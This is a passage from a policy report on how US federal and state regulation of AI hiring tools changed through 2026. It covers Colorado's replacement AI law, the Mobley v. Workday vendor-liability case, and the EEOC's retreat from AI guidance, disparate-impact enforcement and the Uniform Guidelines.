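Employers also dislike following different rules in different places. Thierer counted 642 state AI bills pending on the day of the panel. David Fortney, the employers' lawyer, said in the Regulatory Transparency Project's 2023 discussion that companies do not run one personnel system for Illinois and another for New York. Some of his clients had begun to want a consistent federal rule, but he warned them it might be strict. Sonderling expected large employers to adopt the common requirements everywhere, as many had done with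 European privacy law. One state with strict rules could then change hiring across the country, which burdens employers but appeals to supporters of AI-specific rules.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of "high-risk" systems and businesses using them, and required annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with strong reservations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, lawmakers replaced the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, dropping both the duty of care and the assessments.

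Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, including one about employment, and it requires disclosure and record-keeping. Anyone the decision harms can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

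The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline in *A view from DC*. The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules in October and said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

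Colorado has dropped the yearly assessments, which resemble the audits Sonderling praised. It has kept the disclosure that he thought would bring cases to the EEOC, and the right to human review, which imposes the kind of duty he feared would deter employers.

### Who is liable for a vendor's tool

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills. Sonderling had long said that federal law gives them no such defense. He told Felsberg and Lazzarotti that an employer is "100 percent liable" for a decision it makes with a vendor's software because, under the text of Title VII, only companies, staffing agencies and unions, not vendors, can make employment decisions.

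That account leaves out that Title VII defines an employer to include the employer's agents. *Mobley v. Workday* depends largely on whether Workday, a maker of personnel software, counts as an agent. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued the company in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

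The EEOC was divided over the case. On 28 March 2024 its regional staff told employers in a webinar slide that they would be responsible for a discriminatory tool, "not the vendor", according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*. Twelve days later the agency filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable as an employment agency or as an agent. The EEOC's *Commission Votes* (2024) records that Sonderling and Lucas opposed the brief in a 3–2 vote, but not their reasons.

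In July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court let the disparate-impact claims continue and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Sonderling did not mention the ruling in his interview with Felsberg and Lazzarotti almost four months later.

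Sonderling was right that buying a tool does not relieve the employer of liability, and the agent theory does not change that. His claim that nobody else can be liable now looks doubtful, although no appeals court has ruled on it in this case. The theory also extends his argument that old statutes can handle new technology, since a software company was brought into court under a 1964 law without new legislation.

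The practical reasons to include vendors in the case are that a vendor knows how it trained its model and that a single lawsuit against it could change a tool thousands of employers use. But employers choose the job requirements and decide which features to switch on, so a vendor could be held liable for choices it did not make. Colorado's new law tries to address this by dividing fault between developer and user according to each one's share. It also prevents either from using a contract to escape liability that arises solely from its own actions, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

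Mobley's case has grown since 2024. On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin conditionally certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed for applicants across the country because Workday has its headquarters in California (Miller 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

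Workday is now trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everyone who joins such a lawsuit has been turned down, so their accounts would be similar whether or not the software favored younger applicants.

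Another of Workday's arguments is more awkward for Sonderling's method of judging tools by their results. The company says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. An investigator cannot compare selection rates for older and younger applicants without knowing who is older, and neither the software's code nor a record of the employer's instructions would show applicants' ages. Judge Lin will hear Workday's motion and the plaintiffs' request to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability on 9 March 2027.

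## What happened to the guidance and the disparate-impact test after 2024

Sonderling's approach depends on guidance that employers can rely on and an agency willing to enforce the old laws. Both weakened after he left the EEOC in August 2024. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, including Burrows, and the agency's general counsel. The firings left the Commission without enough members to vote. Trump made Andrea Lucas acting chair, a position that let her take some actions without a vote.

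### The EEOC removes its AI guidance

In early 2025 the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website. This did not change employers' legal duties, because the documents had only explained existing law. But employers lost the agency's view on questions the statutes do not answer directly, such as whether a vendor's false assurance excuses a company that relied on it. Lawyers can still find old copies, but they cannot tell whether the EEOC still agrees with them.

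Burrows had issued the guidance without a vote, which made it quick to publish and to withdraw. Guidance adopted by vote is only a little better protected. The Commission adopted its harassment guidance by vote, after public comment, and repealed it less than two years later, in January 2026. On 28 October 2026 the commissioners also rescinded their 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect, as the EEOC announced the next day. That guidance was relevant to employers whose software filters out applicants with a criminal record.

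Opinion letters, which Sonderling preferred, would have given employers more lasting protection for past conduct. An employer that relied on one keeps its Title VII defense for that conduct even if the Commission later withdraws the letter, but the employer would need new advice for future hiring.

Bradford Kelley, Sonderling's co-author and former chief counsel, thought the federal guidance had achieved little. In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (December 2025), he and Rogers argued that agencies had done "little more than confirm the obvious" point that existing laws apply to AI. The agencies had not explained how those laws apply, so workers got no real protection and employers no practical help. Kelley and Rogers also criticized the agencies, few of which had technical experience with AI, for not inviting public comment first.

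Most of this is an argument for better guidance, not against having guidance. The criticism is fair to the four agencies' joint statement and partly fair to the Title VII document, which never explained how to validate an AI tool. It is less fair to the disability guidance, which gave employers concrete examples of tools that could break the law. The criticism is also awkward for Sonderling, because the point Kelley and Rogers call obvious was the main message of his speeches.

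### Federal agencies stop using disparate impact

By the time Kelley and Rogers published their article, the EEOC had stopped enforcing a large part of the law that they thought obviously applied. Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Its stated objection is that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. A president can set agencies' priorities but cannot repeal Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue on that basis.

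The order's objection does not apply well to AI hiring tools, because an employer can defend a disparity by validating the tool. Victoria Lipnic's task force thought most AI tools could be validated.

Kelley told Ottaway (2025), in *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias*, that anyone who wants to challenge AI will "probably have to use disparate impact". One of the article's examples is an employer that sets its software to prefer certain ZIP codes so that new staff have an easy commute. If few Black people live in those areas, the tool may reject most Black applicants even though nobody meant to exclude them, and without disparate impact those applicants have no obvious claim.

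The order appears to have ended little enforcement. The experts Ottaway interviewed knew of no case in which the EEOC had sued over AI bias on a disparate-impact theory. Kelley complained that the agency under President Biden had published guidance and then "never did anything that we're aware of".

But few others can bring such cases. Rachel See, formerly Sonderling's senior counsel for AI, explained that they require data scientists, specialists in employment testing and a great deal of hiring data. The EEOC has these resources, but a lawyer working alone for a rejected applicant usually does not. Adam Klein, who represents workers, thought that cuts to the agencies' staff and budgets would do more harm than the order. He also thought state laws written for AI would serve workers better than federal discrimination law.

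In September 2025 the EEOC decided to close by the end of that month its pending charges based only on disparate impact. The workers could still sue, but they lost the agency's investigation and its power to subpoena records. This is a serious setback for applicants rejected by software and for Sonderling's method of judging tools by their results.

Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC over the policy. Her charge had alleged that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers no time for bathroom breaks, which was harder on women than on men. She argued that the agency could not refuse to investigate a whole category of charges that Title VII allows. Her charge did not involve hiring software, but the policy also applied to charges about neutral algorithms. The EEOC receives so many charges each year that it has to set priorities, but closing every charge based on one legal theory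 goes further than spending less time on weak ones.

By then the Commission had enough members to vote, and it confirmed the change in its National Enforcement Plan of 4 June 2026. According to The Employer Handbook's *The EEOC Just Told Employers Which Cases It’s Coming After*, the plan repeats the order's phrase "maximum degree possible" and names diversity policies as a priority target. Morgan Lewis (2026) listed alignment with the administration's policies among the plan's principles.

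### The Justice Department's narrower test

Five days after the plan, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, answered a question from Lucas in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the EEOC had been misreading the law and that its approach was unconstitutional because employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it.

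Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination. The office concluded that disparate impact is lawful only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It would change all three steps of a case:

1. The challenger must show, from the first court filing onward, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
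2. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Hiring tests count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
3. The challenger must prove that an alternative would work just as well without costing more. If either point is reasonably debatable, the challenger has not proved enough.

Under the EEOC's older approach, an employer using the tool in Burrows's example, which was trained mostly on men's résumés, would need evidence that its scores relate to the job. Under the new approach, the employer could probably say that comparing applicants with successful employees is a rational way to hire. Marking applicants down for women's basketball is harder to defend, since the sport has no plausible connection to most jobs. But the employer would ask the court to judge the tool as a whole, not one of the hundreds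 of details it uses.

The opinion also creates a problem for the audits that Sonderling recommended, because an employer that finds a disparity is supposed to correct it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a change that looks neutral is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could still remove high school lacrosse from a model because it is unrelated to ability, but removing it because too few Black applicants were passing would be risky on this view. The audit report could become evidence of that motive.

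The Supreme Court was less strict in *Ricci*. It said employers designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. That leaves employers more room to correct a tool before using it than to change the results afterwards.

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including Burrows and another former chair, Jenny Yang, published a reply. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their arguments. The group argued that Title VII has since 1964 banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and that this wording does not seem limited to intentional discrimination. They objected that the office relied heavily on a separate opinion in *Ricci* by Justice Antonin Scalia, which no other justice joined. They also saw no evidence that the usual reading of Title VII pushes employers into hiring by race. They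 warned that the office's opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the needs of the job.

The critics are most convincing on the second step. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" its justification, and that wording is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favor.

The constitutional worry has more support. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former officials reply that drawing electoral districts by race differs greatly from hiring. Title VII also avoids the problem the Court described in 2015, because an employer can justify a disparity.

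Courts do not have to follow the opinion. It does not cover the federal age discrimination law, so it does not address the claims of the older applicants who joined *Mobley v. Workday*.

### The Uniform Guidelines and workforce data

The Office of Legal Counsel also declared the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. It counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a study that shows a test predicts job performance, 19 for a second kind of validation study and 25 for a third, and said that most employers could not understand them. A small company could reasonably find these requirements daunting, but a vendor that advertises its AI tool as a predictor of job performance should have data to support the claim.

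Two of the agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines have since removed them from their regulations. OPM, the federal personnel office, dropped them from its rules for federal hiring, citing the Justice Department's opinion. It kept the requirement that federal hiring tests be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The government therefore holds its own tests to a higher standard than the Justice Department thinks it can demand of private employers. In August, the Labor Department dropped the Guidelines from its rules for federal contractors.

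The EEOC announced its own plans in early July. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two actions. One would rescind the parts of the Uniform Guidelines that interpret the law, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other would end the related record-keeping duties after a public comment period.

The EEOC planned no public comment on the first action. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), the agency gave little explanation except that the Uniform Guidelines predate the Civil Rights Act of 1991. If the EEOC goes ahead this way, it will repeat the fault that Kelley and Rogers found in the AI guidance. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. There was no sign of a final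 rule by early December.

Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. Employers could still be held liable and could still raise job-relatedness as a defense, since both are in the statute. According to National Law Review, courts may continue to use the same principles, which reflect decades of research and Supreme Court decisions, but an employer could no longer count on that. An employer that followed Sonderling's advice to audit its tools would then have no current federal standard for the audit.

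Ending the record-keeping duties could damage his approach even more. Employers must now keep records that show how their selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnicity. Without these records, an investigator could not compare selection rates. The missing ages in *Mobley v. Workday* pose a similar problem. Lawyers are advising employers to keep collecting the data for their own defense, but under attorney-client privilege, which would make the data harder for applicants and investigators to obtain.

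On 21 July 2026 the Commission voted 2–1 to propose ending another source of data, the annual workforce reports it has collected since 1966. The reports summarize employees' race and sex (EEOC, 2026). Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must file them. The reports typically cover more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

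The agency argued that the reports are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" and that their burden outweighs their benefit (quoted in Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It had earlier estimated that they cost employers about $273 million a year. Lucas added that the reports may encourage racial stereotyping and lead employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the Commission, voted against the proposal and accused her colleagues of "kneecapping" the agency's ability to protect workers.

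The reports are of limited use against a biased hiring tool because they count employees, not applicants, and so cannot show whom the software rejected. But the EEOC has used them to choose priorities and inform investigations. An employer with far fewer women than similar companies might deserve a closer look, and a commissioner considering a charge over a hidden tool has few other leads.

### Sonderling at the Labor Department

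Sonderling took no part in the EEOC's decisions after he left, and the Labor Department does not supervise the EEOC.

At the Labor Department, Sonderling has continued to favor the methods he supported as a commissioner. In June 2025 the department launched an opinion-letter program covering five of its agencies, and in July it revived the pay self-audit program he had helped create. He promoted both as deputy secretary. When Trump chose him for Secretary a year later, Tornone (2026), in *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL*, noted his support for self-audits and business-friendly regulation. These programs cover matters such as wages, benefits and workplace safety, not whether an employer's résumé-screening tool discriminates.

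At Sonderling's Senate confirmation hearing on 16 July 2026, Republicans invited him to discuss retirement plans and AI in the workforce, according to PLANADVISER's *Labor Secretary Nominee Sonderling Faces Senate Questions on Ethics, AI*. In his opening statement, he listed "restoring compliance assistance", meaning help for employers who want to follow the law, among the Labor Department's achievements. Democrats questioned his support for Trump's labor policies. Senator Patty Murray said the department had fired most of the staff who protect workers from discrimination by federal contractors, according to Freking (2026), *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*.

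That office had enforced the department's contractor rules, including its version of the Uniform Guidelines. The department published its repeal of those rules on 21 August 2026, according to HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations* (2026), and the repeal took effect on 26 October. Sonderling was officially responsible for the repeal, as acting Secretary when it was published and as confirmed Secretary when it took effect. But the repeal is weak evidence of his view of the Uniform Guidelines, because the rules rested on a 1965 executive order that Trump had revoked in January 2025, before Sonderling joined the department.

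In a related rule, the department stopped requiring contractors to invite applicants and employees to say whether they have a disability. It argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids the practice, although the EEOC's lawyers had earlier concluded that it does not. Contractors will therefore have less data to check how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants.

Sonderling has made no known public comment on the EEOC's removal of its AI guidance, its closure of disparate-impact charges or its plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. His silence does not show whether he agrees with these decisions.
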